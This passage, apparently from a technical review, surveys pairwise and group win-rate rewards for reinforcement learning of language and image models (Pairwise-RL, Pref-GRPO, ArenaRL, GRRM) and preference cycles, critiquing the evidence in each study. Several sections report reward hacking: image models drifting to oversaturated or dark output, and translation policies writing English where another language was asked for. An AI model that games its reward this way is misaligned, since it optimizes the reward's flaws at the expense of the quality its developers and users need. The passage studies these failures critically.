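For that experiment, Xu and colleagues trained an in-house model with 70 billion parameters twice, once with ordinary PPO and once with Pairwise-RL. On ByteDance's internal tests, the overall score rose from 50.9 to 52.3. The largest gains were in language tasks (45.2 to 48.2), long texts (70.6 to 73.1) and reasoning (48.7 to 51.1), and science and mathematics questions fell slightly, from 59.2 to 58.8. The results on public benchmarks were also mixed:

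| Benchmark | Ordinary PPO | Pairwise-RL |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 74.1 | 74.9 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 88.3 | 88.4 |
| KOR-Bench (reasoning with unfamiliar rules) | 50.2 | 54.2 |
| BBH (assorted hard tasks) | 90.5 | 90.0 |
| MATH | 82.5 | 82.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 47.4 | 45.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 84.3 | 86.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 52.1 | 55.1 |

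The average gain across these eight benchmarks is about one point. Xu and colleagues give a single figure for each method, with no repeated runs or error bars, so small differences are hard to interpret. *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), ByteDance's report on a reasoning model, says that two reinforcement learning runs can differ by as much as 10 points. That figure describes unusually unstable training and may not apply here, but gains of one to four points from single runs still warrant caution.

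The comparison also doesn't show which part of Pairwise-RL helped, because the two runs differed in the judge, the use of a baseline, the range of the reward and the input to the value model. A useful control would have kept the scalar reward model and applied a sigmoid to the score difference between y and y\*. Xu and colleagues include this variant in their equations but do not report results for it.

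### Choosing the baseline response

Using the smaller model, Xu and colleagues varied how they picked y\* from the starting model's responses. "Best of 1" means a single random response.

| Baseline response | Overall score after training |
|---|---|
| Worst of 5 | 40.1 |
| Best of 1 | 39.2 |
| Best of 5 | 40.7 |
| Best of 10 | 41.1 |
| Best of 15 | 41.4 |
| Best of 30 | 41.7 |
| Best of 40 | 41.3 |
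| Best of 50 | 41.2 |

Xu and colleagues explain the rise from best of 5 to best of 30 by the quality of the baseline. A policy has room to go from losing to winning against a strong baseline, but if it already beats a weak one, it can only win by more. If a judge could rank responses perfectly, a new response from the starting model would beat the best of n earlier ones with probability 1/(n + 1), which is 17% for n = 5 and about 3% for n = 30. Real judges are less decisive, so the rewards at the start of training were probably closer to 50%.

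They attribute the decline after 30 to the scalar reward model that selects y\*. With more responses to choose from, the top score is more likely to reflect a scoring error rather than a better answer. This is overoptimization in choosing the baseline, before the policy is trained.

Surprisingly, the worst of 5 responses made a better baseline than a random response. Xu and colleagues attribute this to stability. A random response may be excellent for one prompt and poor for the next, so the same reward of 0.7 can reflect different levels of quality. The worst of 5 is more consistently poor. To support this explanation, they measured each baseline's quality by how often the starting model beat it, and its stability by how much that win rate varied between prompts. Models trained against weaker or less stable baselines tended to score lower.

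The explanation is plausible, but some of the differences it is meant to explain are small. The decline from best of 30 to best of 50 is only 0.5 points, and results within categories vary by more than that. The reasoning score dropped from 43.3 to 40.4 between best of 30 and best of 40, and a random baseline gave the best coding score, 18.6. The 2.5-point gap between using a random response and using the best of 30 as the baseline is better evidence that the choice of baseline matters than the position of the peak is.

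### Did reward hacking fall?

Xu and colleagues claim that Pairwise-RL significantly reduced reward hacking, and they attribute the gains in reasoning mainly to this effect. They argue that comparison with y\* keeps the policy from perfecting details that raise the reward without affecting real performance. They set the KL weight to only 0.001 because, they say, the policy could move far from the starting model without hacking the reward. At that weight, a gain of 0.01 in win probability offsets the penalty for an increase of 10 in KL divergence, and the limit of exp(1/τ) on changes in the odds is too large to have any practical effect.

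They measured the judge's accuracy on labeled pairs and the finished models' benchmark scores, and inferred the reduction in reward hacking from the benchmark gains. Their paper does not plot the judge's reward alongside an independent measure of quality during training, compare the two methods at the same KL divergence, or count the responses that exploited the judge.

Less reward hacking could explain the better benchmark scores, but so could a more accurate judge. The pairwise judge was more accurate than the scalar model on two of the three test sets, which could improve the policy even if both methods were equally easy to exploit. A direct test would repeat the gold-model experiment of Gao and colleagues with both rewards and compare how far each policy can move before its true quality falls. Xu and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument about bounded rewards, based on the flattening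 of the sigmoid.

### Baselines in other systems

ByteDance used the pairwise judge again in Seed1.5-Thinking, for tasks with no checkable answer, such as creative writing, translation and role-play. For mathematics problems, a verifier compared the model's answer with a reference answer. According to *Seed1.5-Thinking*, the pairwise reward made training on a mix of the two kinds of task more stable. The developers suggest that this is because it produces fewer outlying scores than a conventional reward model and so fits better with the verifier's rewards. They give no figures for this effect and, in describing the reward, do not say how they chose the response for comparison.

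Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give more detailed evidence in *RRC*. They trained the 2024 model Llama-3.1-8B with several kinds of reward. One was the probability of beating a single response that the current policy generated by always choosing the most likely next token. Because the policy changes during training, this baseline is not strictly fixed. Another reward counted wins against several responses from a frozen reference policy. The table shows results on three chat benchmarks for 8-billion-parameter reward models and a policy that reasoned before answering.

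| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar score | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 |
| Probability of beating one response | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 |
| Wins against several fixed responses | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 |
| Same, with 8 judge votes per comparison | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 |

Replacing the scalar score with the probability of beating one response improved results a little on two benchmarks and worsened them on the third. Counting wins against several fixed responses did clearly better on all three. The fraction of wins estimates P(y beats π' | x) for a frozen opponent policy π', so it is a sampled version of the objective at the start of this section. With 8 opponents, its standard error can be as high as 0.18.

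Wang and colleagues found that 8 or 16 opponents were enough for most of the gain. With 256, performance levelled off or dipped slightly, perhaps because many of the responses were near-duplicates. They attribute the better method's advantage to the frozen policy being a steadier standard than the current one. Their comparison alone can't confirm this, because that method also used more opponents and replaced the judge's token probabilities with counted wins.

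Other developers choose the opponent from the responses the policy has just sampled. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes a "pivot" method that picks one of n responses at random and compares it with each of the others in both orders, which takes 2(n − 1) comparisons. The pivot may be strong for one prompt and weak for the next, which is the problem Xu and colleagues saw with a random baseline, but all the other responses in a group face the same pivot.

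Some developers avoid comparisons during policy training because the resulting reward depends on the opponent. *Think Before You Score* (2026), a paper on image generation, cites this dependence as a drawback of reference-based rewards, along with the computation needed to compare every pair in a large group. The system trains its reward model partly on pairwise preferences, but rewards the policy with a separate score for each image.

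## Win rates within a group of sampled responses

A fixed baseline may be too weak or too strong for a given prompt, and the policy can improve well past it during training. Comparing the policy's own samples with one another keeps the opposing responses at roughly the policy's current level. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) already samples several responses to each prompt, so a developer only has to change the reward.

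### From scores to group win rates

In standard GRPO, the policy writes G responses to a prompt and a reward model scores each one. A program then turns each reward r_i into an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / (standard deviation),

using the mean and standard deviation of the group's G rewards. The group's mean replaces PPO's value model, since it estimates what a typical response to this prompt earns. Dividing by the standard deviation gives every group the same overall weight, whether its rewards lie far apart or close together.

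To use win rates, a judge compares each response with the other G − 1, and the reward becomes

w_i = (number of other responses that y_i beats) / (G − 1).

The reward w_i for response y_i is the fraction of the other sampled responses it beats, so a response that beats two of three others gets 2/3. The other responses are sampled from the current policy π, so w_i estimates P(y_i beats π | x). The estimate is noisy because, in a group of eight, each response is compared with only seven others. SPO, an earlier self-play method, also rewarded a model's samples with their win rates against one another.

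Each comparison produces one win, or half a win for each response if the judge declares a tie. The wins in a group of G responses therefore total G(G − 1)/2, and the average win rate is always 1/2. As in self-play, this means the average reward can't show whether the policy is improving.

### Pref-GRPO

*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied group win rates to text-to-image generation, where they had seen clear reward hacking. When they trained an image model on scores from HPSv2, a scalar reward model, the scores kept rising while the images became oversaturated, and quality collapsed at around step 160. Training on UnifiedReward, another scalar model, made the images unnaturally dark.

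The paper blames the division by the standard deviation. Images generated from one prompt tend to look alike, so their scores have a tiny standard deviation. Dividing by it turns trivial gaps into large advantages, which the paper calls "illusory advantage", and the policy then optimizes for quirks of the reward model. HPSv2's scores were more tightly clustered than UnifiedReward's, and images from the policy trained on it degraded sooner, which fits this account.

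To fix this, they sample eight images per prompt, have a pairwise judge called UnifiedReward-Think pick the better image in each pair, and use each image's win rate as its reward in the GRPO formula. They fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev, an open image model, on 5,000 prompts and used the same prompts for the scalar-reward runs. In the table, UniGenBench and GenEval measure how well images match their prompts, while PickScore and the aesthetic score measure image quality.

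| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (FLUX.1-dev) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 22.42 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 | 22.62 | 6.20 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 22.88 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward scores turned into win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 | 22.91 | 6.35 |
| Pairwise judge's win rates (Pref-GRPO) | 69.46 | 70.53 | 23.02 | 6.52 |

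Pref-GRPO came first on every measure. Its largest gains on UniGenBench over training on UnifiedReward scores were in rendering text (34.44 to 47.13) and logical reasoning (32.05 to 44.09). The same team created UniGenBench, which uses Gemini 2.5 Pro as the evaluator. Gemini's judgments matched the majority of five human annotators on 83% of 400 test items.

The evidence on reward hacking is mostly visual. Wang and colleagues show score curves next to sample images, in which the Pref-GRPO model keeps the original style while the others darken or oversaturate, but they do not count how many images show these faults. The two quality metrics in the table did not detect the problem. The HPSv2 model beat the untrained model on both, although its images matched their prompts less well. Either these metrics miss oversaturation or the team measured a checkpoint from before the collapse. Either way,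 Pref-GRPO's high scores on the same metrics are weak evidence that it avoided hacking.

### What the normalization does to win rates

Pref-GRPO's formula also divides by the standard deviation, and an example shows why this matters for the diagnosis. The four scores in the first row differ by thousandths, while the win rates in the second row range from 0 to 1.

| Rewards in the group | Advantages after normalization |
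|---|---|
| Scores 0.700, 0.701, 0.702, 0.703 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| Win rates 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| Scores 0.700, 0.701, 0.702, 0.900 | −0.59, −0.58, −0.57, 1.73 |

The first two rows give identical advantages. Wang and colleagues list the wider spread of win rates as a benefit, but the division cancels that spread. If a judge always picks a winner and its verdicts contain no cycles, four nearly identical images receive the same advantages as four images of very different quality.

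The paper also derives that the gradient's size is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards. That is correct if the gaps between rewards stay fixed, but the gaps also shrink when rewards cluster together. Normalized advantages have a standard deviation of 1 in any group whose rewards are not all equal, so tightly clustered rewards produce updates of normal size rather than unusually large ones, though these updates may be mostly noise.

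Noise is a problem for scores. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model score the same group of responses repeatedly. For their example query, a single response's scores varied between repetitions about as much as scores varied between different responses in the group. Win rates help only if the comparisons are more reliable than the scores.

Win rates change the advantages when scores are unevenly spaced, as in the table's third row. Ranking lowers the advantage of the response that scores 0.900 from 1.73 to 1.34. In a group of 16, a single outlier's advantage can reach 3.87 with scores but at most 1.63 with win rates that contain no ties. This limits the damage when a reward model scores one response far too high. But ranking also widens the gaps between the other three responses' advantages from about 0.01 to 0.89, which is the kind of inflation Pref-GRPO was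 meant to remove.

To keep small differences small, a developer could use the judge's probabilities instead of hard wins and leave out the division. If the probabilities come from applying a sigmoid to the first row's scores, the best response has an average win probability of 0.5005, so its advantage would be 0.0005 instead of 1.34.

### Better judgments or better arithmetic

Wang and colleagues ran a control that separates the effect of the reward format from that of the judge. They kept UnifiedReward's scores but converted them into win rates within each group. This added 0.70 points on UniGenBench, and replacing UnifiedReward with a pairwise judge added another 5.14. On GenEval the two steps added 0.85 and 2.40 points. Most of the measured improvement therefore came with the new judge. But the two judges are different models, so the gain may not come entirely from seeing two images side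 by side.

The authors interpret the control differently. In their sample images, the conversion alone removed much of the dark drift, and they call relative comparison the key stabilizing factor. The two interpretations are compatible, since a change could reduce an artifact without greatly improving how well images match their prompts. Converting scores to win rates keeps the order within each group, so any benefit must come from changing the spacing between scores, most likely by compressing outliers. They didn't test this directly, for instance by clipping extreme scores.

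*GOPO* (2026) offers a similar comparison for text. It keeps a scalar reward model but uses only the rank of each response within its group. It reached ordinary GRPO's final validation reward in less training time, by step 175. The step-175 model won 52% of comparisons against the final GRPO model, so the two were nearly evenly matched.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 2 between two reward scores means the higher-scored response has an 88% chance of winning, so gaps carry information when the reward model is well calibrated. GOPO discards the gaps and keeps only the order of the scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the reason that reward models learn from pairwise comparisons, so only the order is trustworthy. That claim is too strong for a well-calibrated model, but discarding the gaps is a sensible precaution when calibration is poor.

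### Pairwise variants of GRPO

Yu (2026), in *A Unified Pair-GRPO Family*, goes further and trains on single pairs. In the Soft-Pair-GRPO version, the preferred response earns +1 and the other −1. Yu uses an approximation to prove that the resulting update points in the same direction as GRPO's. Groups of two don't need the approximation, because two unequal rewards always lie equally far from their mean, so ordinary GRPO already turns them into +1 and −1.

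Hard-Pair-GRPO instead builds a target policy that moves a little probability from the losing response to the winning one and leaves the probabilities of all other responses unchanged. The amount moved starts at 0.02 and shrinks during training. It's unclear how this works for whole responses, because a language model usually assigns any particular long response a probability far below 0.02.

With the 2023 model Llama-2-7B-Chat, Yu reports win rates on UltraFeedback of 76.3% for GRPO, 77.8% for the soft version and 81.9% for the hard version. But another table in the paper lists 79.4% for the soft version. This discrepancy is as large as the soft version's gain over GRPO, so the gain is weak evidence that the soft version is better.

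A later draft by Yu provides better evidence, although it comes from small networks on simulated control tasks. The labels came from the true score, and Yu fixed the main tests before running the experiments. Across four tasks with ten runs each, training on comparisons did not differ significantly from GRPO with the scores themselves. The results were precise enough to establish equivalence on only one task, LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task. Discarding the size of accurate scores therefore brought no clear benefit.

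Language models, however, were better at comparing than at scoring. Yu gave two Gemini 3.5 Flash models written descriptions of landing attempts. The models picked the better attempt in about 65–66% of pairs when they compared the two directly, and in 55–57% when they scored each separately from 0 to 10, with ties counted as half right. About half of the scored pairs were ties, so much of the gain from direct comparison probably comes from breaking ties, as in Landesberg's experiment.

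The kind of error matters as well as the number of errors. When Yu flipped a random 25% of the labels on LunarLander, the final score fell from 262 to 70, but it fell only to 258 when about the same share of errors fell on near-ties. Pref-GRPO lost only 1.5 points on UniGenBench when Wang and colleagues flipped 10% of verdicts at random. Random flips pull every expected win rate toward 1/2 by the same proportion and add noise. Normalization undoes the pull toward 1/2, but the noise remains. Neither random-flip test covers a judge that consistently favors the wrong feature.

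### Tournaments and other cheaper schemes

A full round robin compares every pair, which takes 28 comparisons for 8 responses and 120 for 16. Pref-GRPO runs the judge in parallel to handle this. With groups of 8, computing the rewards took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3 on the team's hardware, and with groups of 16 it took 22 seconds instead of 5. The number of queries equals the number of pairs, so the judge apparently saw each pair in only one order.

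Comparisons are far more expensive when each response is a long record of an AI agent's reasoning and tool use. ArenaRL, a system from Alibaba, addresses this case. Its judge reads two such records in both orders and scores them against a written rubric. Zhang and colleagues tried five ways of choosing the pairs:

- In anchor ranking, every response meets one response that the policy generated by always choosing the most likely token.
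- In a Swiss system, responses with the same record of wins and losses meet in each round.
- In double elimination, a response drops out after two defeats, starting from a random draw.
- In seeded single elimination, anchor ranking sets the seeds, and the strongest seed then meets the weakest in a knockout.
- In a round robin, every response meets every other.

Each scheme produces a ranking, which the system converts to evenly spaced rewards between 0 and 1. These equal the win rates from a round robin with no ties or cycles. The table shows how often the trained model, with 8 billion parameters, beat reference answers from strong commercial models on Open-Travel, the team's travel-planning benchmark. Each group had 8 responses.

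| Scheme | Comparisons per group | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | none | 16.4 |
| Anchor ranking | 7 | 27.8 |
| Swiss system | 12 | 28.3 |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2 |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 32.5 |
| Round robin | 28 | 32.9 |

Seeded elimination nearly matched the round robin with half the comparisons. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the seeding, which keeps two strong responses from being paired in the first round. The benchmark has 250 requests, so sampling error alone is around three points, and schemes with similar scores could easily change order in another run.

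Saving comparisons matters more in larger groups. Seeded elimination among 16 responses takes 30 comparisons, about as many as a full round robin among 8. It raised the win rate to 41.8%, higher than the round robin did, but the policy had to generate twice as many responses.

Zhang and colleagues also compared ArenaRL with GRPO that scored each response separately. On Open-Travel, GRPO started and ended at 16.4%. On three open-ended writing benchmarks, the average score rose from 72.2 before reinforcement learning to 73.6 with GRPO and 80.3 with ArenaRL. On a research benchmark, GRPO produced valid answers to only 17 of 100 questions, compared with 99 for ArenaRL, so GRPO's win rate there is based on very few cases.

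These gaps are large, but the comparison favors ArenaRL. The scoring judge was given only the final answers, while ArenaRL's judge was also given the reasoning and tool calls. Qwen3-Max was also both the judge during training and one of the two evaluators on Open-Travel and the research benchmark. The automatic evaluations agreed with human ones 73.9% of the time, so Qwen3-Max's biases are unlikely to explain the whole gain.

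*Tournament-GRPO* (2026) applies a similar idea to long-form writing. The program shuffles the responses and splits them into small groups, and a language model picks a set number of winners from each. Winners earn points and advance to the next round. The program repeats the tournament several times and adds up the points, so a response gains less from being grouped with weak opponents by chance.

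### Ranking a whole group at once

A judge can also read and rank all the responses in one pass. In *GRRM*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built such a judge for machine translation. It reads the source text and up to four translations, writes a comparison, ranks them and gives each a score consistent with the ranking. GRPO uses these scores as rewards. They are relative to the group but are not win rates, so the spacing between responses can vary. In their tests, the judge was 1.5 times as fast as a generative judge that scored each translation separately.

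Existing models judged translations more accurately when they were given them together. Gemini 2.5 Pro ordered 70.1% of pairs correctly when it was given the whole group and 56.2% when it scored each translation alone. The measure counts a tie as an error unless the reference labels also contain a tie, which penalizes separate scoring for giving several translations full marks. But ties are also a problem in training, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group whose scores are all equal.

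Yang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B to translate. Its average score for translating from English into seven other languages rose by 7.5 points on BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity to human translations, and by 15.9 points with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge.

The control runs produced a case of reward hacking. Policies trained with a Bradley–Terry model or a generative judge that scored translations separately often wrote English when the task asked for another language, and these reward models failed to penalize it. The policy trained with the group judge did not do this. All three reward models learned from the same Chinese–English source data, which suggests that comparing translations side by side helped expose the error. The group judge doesn't use hard win rates, so the result provides little evidence for or against calculating rewards from rankings.

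### Groups that all fail or all succeed

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that when every translation in a group is poor, the best of them still earns a high reward. Any reward based only on rank within the group has this problem, and they suggest adding an absolute measure of quality.

A judge that compares responses can fail to guide training early on, when nearly every response is a failure. In Yu's draft, a Gemini model ranked written descriptions of attempts to land a spacecraft on the left half of a pad. In tests before training, the judge preferred a landing on the left to one on the right in 98% of pairs, but the spacecraft crashed in every episode of all five training runs. At the start, the judge was almost always comparing two crashes, and it could not recognize a near-landing because the descriptions left out speed and leg contact.

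After Yu added those details, all five runs learned to favor the left side, but only 27% of attempts ended in a landing, compared with 92% when the labels came from the true objective. The judge's accuracy was still close to chance on pairs of similar crashes.

Comparisons can be more useful when every response succeeds. If all the programs in a group pass their tests, a pass/fail reward gives each the same value and GRPO has nothing to learn from. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the policy compares pairs of its own successful attempts at a software task and chooses the one with better debugging and editing behavior. Every ten training steps, the researchers checked 200 of these verdicts against those of Kimi K2.5, an outside model. Agreement was generally between 0.6 and 0.7 on macro F1, where 1 is a perfect match. Late in training, agreement fell somewhat even as the policy's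 performance on later tests kept improving.

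## Intransitive preferences and what a single score loses

When preferences run in a cycle, no set of scores can represent them. How much this matters depends on how common cycles are and where they come from. They may come from one person's inconsistent choices, a group of people who are each consistent but disagree, or an unreliable model judge.

### Why scores cannot form a cycle

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each more than half the time. To match all three results, the scores would need r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A). The first two imply r(A) > r(C), which contradicts the third. This argument doesn't depend on the sigmoid, so replacing it with a different increasing function of the score gap would not help.

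In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove the converse, that if there are no ties or cycles, responses can be scored so that the majority's choice scores higher in every pair. They also show that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so checking every group of three responses is enough to rule out cycles.

Scores can rank responses correctly and still give the wrong win probabilities. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.6, the odds are 1.5 to 1 in each case, so A must beat C with odds of 2.25 to 1, or a probability of 0.69. If raters prefer A to C with probability 0.9, no scores can reproduce all three numbers, even though the preferences contain no cycle. Ten responses have 45 pairwise probabilities, but their scores provide only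 nine free numbers, because adding a constant to every score changes none of the probabilities. Embedding models such as the General Preference Model can represent cycles, and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) attributes this ability to the skew-symmetry of their pairwise score.

### Three consistent people

A group can have cyclic preferences even if none of its members does. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the French mathematician who described it in 1785. Munos and colleagues give an example with three people and three responses. Each person scores every response and prefers the higher-scoring one in any pair.

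| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | y₃, y₁, y₂ |
| Person 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | y₂, y₃, y₁ |
| Person 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 | y₁, y₂, y₃ |

Persons 1 and 3 prefer y₁ to y₂, persons 2 and 3 prefer y₂ to y₃, and persons 1 and 2 prefer y₃ to y₁. For a randomly chosen person, y₁ therefore beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃, and y₃ beats y₁, each with probability 2/3. A separate set of scores for each person would represent all of these preferences, and the cycle appears only when a developer pools the votes. Averaging the three people's scores doesn't produce a ranking either, because every response averages 5.

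If three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next with the same probability, that probability can be at most two-thirds when every rater is consistent. A consistent rater can agree with at most two of the three claims "y₁ beats y₂", "y₂ beats y₃" and "y₃ beats y₁", so the three win probabilities can't add up to more than 2. In the earlier embedding example, each response beat the next with probability 0.70, for a total of 2.1, so no group of consistent raters could have produced those probabilities.

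A pairwise preference model can represent the three probabilities of 2/3, but not the raters' rankings that produced them. Its output would be the same if every rater chose at random with those probabilities.

### How sampling changes the scores

A Bradley–Terry model trained on this group's votes still produces scores. Munos and colleagues work out what these scores preserve, assuming unlimited data and pairs in which both responses come from the same policy π. For every response y that π can produce, the best fit satisfies

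P_BT(y beats π) = P(y beats π),

where P_BT is the win probability that the scores imply. In words, the fit matches each response's average win probability over the sampled responses and nothing finer. Training adjusts a response's score until the two averages agree. Errors on individual pairs can remain as long as they cancel out.

The averages depend on how often π produces each response. The table applies the result to the three-person example.

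| Share of samples (y₁, y₂, y₃) | Average win probability | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.50, 0.46, 0.54 | 0, −0.17, 0.17 |
| 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 0.54, 0.50, 0.46 | 0.17, 0, −0.17 |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 0.46, 0.54, 0.50 | −0.17, 0.17, 0 |

With equal shares, the scores imply that each response has a 50% chance of beating any other. With unequal shares, the response that beats the most common one gets the top score, so changing the shares can put any of the three first even if every rater's preferences stay the same. In the second row, the scores imply that y₃ beats y₂ 58% of the time, although two-thirds of the group prefer y₂.

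Munos and colleagues prove that whenever the best Bradley–Terry fit gets any pair wrong, collecting comparisons from some other policy that produces the same responses in different proportions would lead to different scores. This matters in practice because developers often collect comparisons from the starting model, and the mix of responses then changes during training. In the ideal case, a pairwise model avoids the problem because it can learn each pair's probability separately. With limited data, it must still extrapolate to pairs unlike those in its training set.

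The same result shows that a single score is good enough when the opponent is the frozen starting model and the comparisons also came from that model. Win probabilities computed from the scores are then exactly right when averaged over the opponent's responses, even if the preferences are cyclic, and a higher score always means a higher average win probability against that model. The lost information starts to matter when the opponent changes, as in self-play.

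### Cycles in one person's choices

Several experiments in the 1950s and early 1960s looked for cycles in individual preferences and found no significant ones. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) designed five gambles to produce such cycles. Gamble a paid $5.00 with probability 7/24. Each later gamble raised the probability by 1/24 and cut the payoff by 25 cents, so gamble e paid $4.00 with probability 11/24. Students saw each probability as a black sector on a disc, with no number, which made small differences in probability harder to judge than differences in payoff.

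Tversky expected some students to choose the higher payoff when the probabilities looked nearly equal, and the higher probability when they clearly differed. These students would prefer a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, but e to a. A rater comparing chatbot answers could produce the same pattern by choosing the shorter answer when two are about equally accurate, and the more accurate one when the difference in accuracy is large.

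Tversky screened eighteen Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose choices showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times and played some of the chosen gambles for real money. Six of the eight produced cycles, and Tversky judged five of these statistically significant. The first participant chose a over b in 75% of trials, b over c in 85%, c over d in 80%, and d over e in 85%, but e over a in 85%. When Tversky later explained transitivity to the participants, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it.

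The experiment was meant to test whether reliable cycles can occur, not how often they do. The spacing of the gambles also affected how many students met the screening criterion. In a further test with 36 students, 13 met it with the original gambles, but only 6 and 8 did with two other sets.

Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, explain that Tversky's finding remained controversial because his analysis did not allow each participant a different true preference order. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, raise a more basic objection to Tversky's rule that a gamble counts as preferred if a participant chose it more than half the time. The rule treats one person's repeated choices like votes, and majority votes can cycle even when every voter is consistent.

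Their example is a professor who always meets her student at whichever of three places is closest to her classroom. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, so each day has its own consistent ranking of the places, as each person did in the three-person example. Over the term, she prefers the first place to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, each two-thirds of the time.

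Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested whether the choices broke the limit of 2, which they write as a "triangle inequality". The first participant chose a over c in 70% of trials, c over e in 60% and e over a in 85%, for a total of 2.15. With only 20 choices per pair, though, chance could easily explain the excess. Only one of the eight participants broke the limits significantly. The team then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles. Two of the 54 resulting sets of choices showed significant violations, about as many as chance would produce, and both came from the same student.

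The dispute has continued. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, applied corrected tests to Tversky's data and found significant majority cycles in three of the eight participants. They also pooled five experiments with 116 participants. Models that predict majority cycles fitted best for almost 30% of participants, or 35% in a Bayesian analysis. Models that predict violations of the stricter limit, which switching between consistent rankings can't explain, fitted best for about 16%, or 23% in the Bayesian analysis. These percentages count as non-cyclic 26 people whom the original researchers screened out and whose data were unavailable. But the gambles were designed to produce cycles, so the figures are a poor guide to how often raters' judgments of text are cyclic.

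### Cycles in model judges

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for cycles in the preferences of two judges now long out of date, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. For each instruction in the AlpacaEval benchmark, each judge compared three chatbots' answers in pairs, reading each pair in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed a cycle on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, depending on the chatbots, and most often when all three were closely matched. GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences formed a cycle on 21% to 23%.

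A judge that tossed a coin for every pair would produce cycles 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. GPT-3.5-Turbo was therefore close to chance. On more than 96% of instructions, at least one of its verdicts depended on the order of the answers.

A judge that has a consistent ranking but reverses each verdict independently with probability e would produce cycles at a rate of e(1 − e). An error rate of about 4% to 9% would match GPT-4-Turbo's cycle rates, so those rates alone do not show that its underlying preferences are cyclic.

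Position bias explains only some of the cycles, since GPT-4-Turbo still produced cycles on instructions where none of its verdicts depended on the order of the answers. Xu and colleagues suspect that the judge's hidden criteria can make its preferences cyclic when answers are similar in quality. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased the number of cycles.

Most of this intransitivity disappears when win rates are averaged over many instructions. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, no three of 20 chatbots formed a cycle in their overall win rates, but smaller inconsistencies remained. GPT-4-Turbo, which was also one of the chatbots, tied with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. The Bradley–Terry formula then predicts that GPT-4-Turbo should also beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. Only 20% of the chatbots kept the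 same rank regardless of which chatbot served as the baseline.

A model's repeated choices can also cycle because they mix several orderings, each consistent on its own, which is the explanation Regenwetter and colleagues give for cycles in people's choices. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) treats a model's choices as such a mixture and recovers the separate preferences from the combined data.

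### How often cycles should occur

Liu and colleagues approach the question mathematically. A population can divide in any proportions among the six possible rankings of three responses. In a simulation that treated all divisions as equally likely, about 6% produced a cycle.

They then consider a panel of at least three labelers who each rank n responses. In the simplest version, every labeler picks a ranking at random, and the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. With three labelers, for example, any three responses form a cycle with probability 1/18. Ten responses contain 120 groups of three, so we expect six or seven cycles among them.

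Liu and colleagues' theorem supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that reward models will almost certainly fail to capture human preferences. In the theorem's more realistic version, each labeler builds a ranking by drawing responses one at a time, and each remaining response's chance of being next is proportional to a fixed weight. Across the whole population, the probability that one response ranks above another is then its weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, so the population's preferences have no cycles. The cycles come from sampling only a small panel of labelers. A scalar model fitted to enough of these labelers would be correct, and a model that reproduced one panel's cycles would be fitting noise.

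Many preference datasets have only one vote per pair, which makes false cycles even more likely. Suppose the InstructGPT labelers shared one true ranking and made independent errors at the same rate e on every pair. Two labelers would then disagree on a pair with probability 2e(1 − e), and single votes on a group of three responses would form a cycle half as often. Their actual disagreement rate of 27.4% would imply cycles in about 14% of these groups, even though no labeler's true preferences were cyclic.

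### Information or noise

One argument for preserving cycles is the three-person example, where the cycle reflects a real division and the scalar model's top choice depends on which responses the developer happened to sample. But ordinary errors also produce cycles at a high rate, which is a reason to smooth them away.

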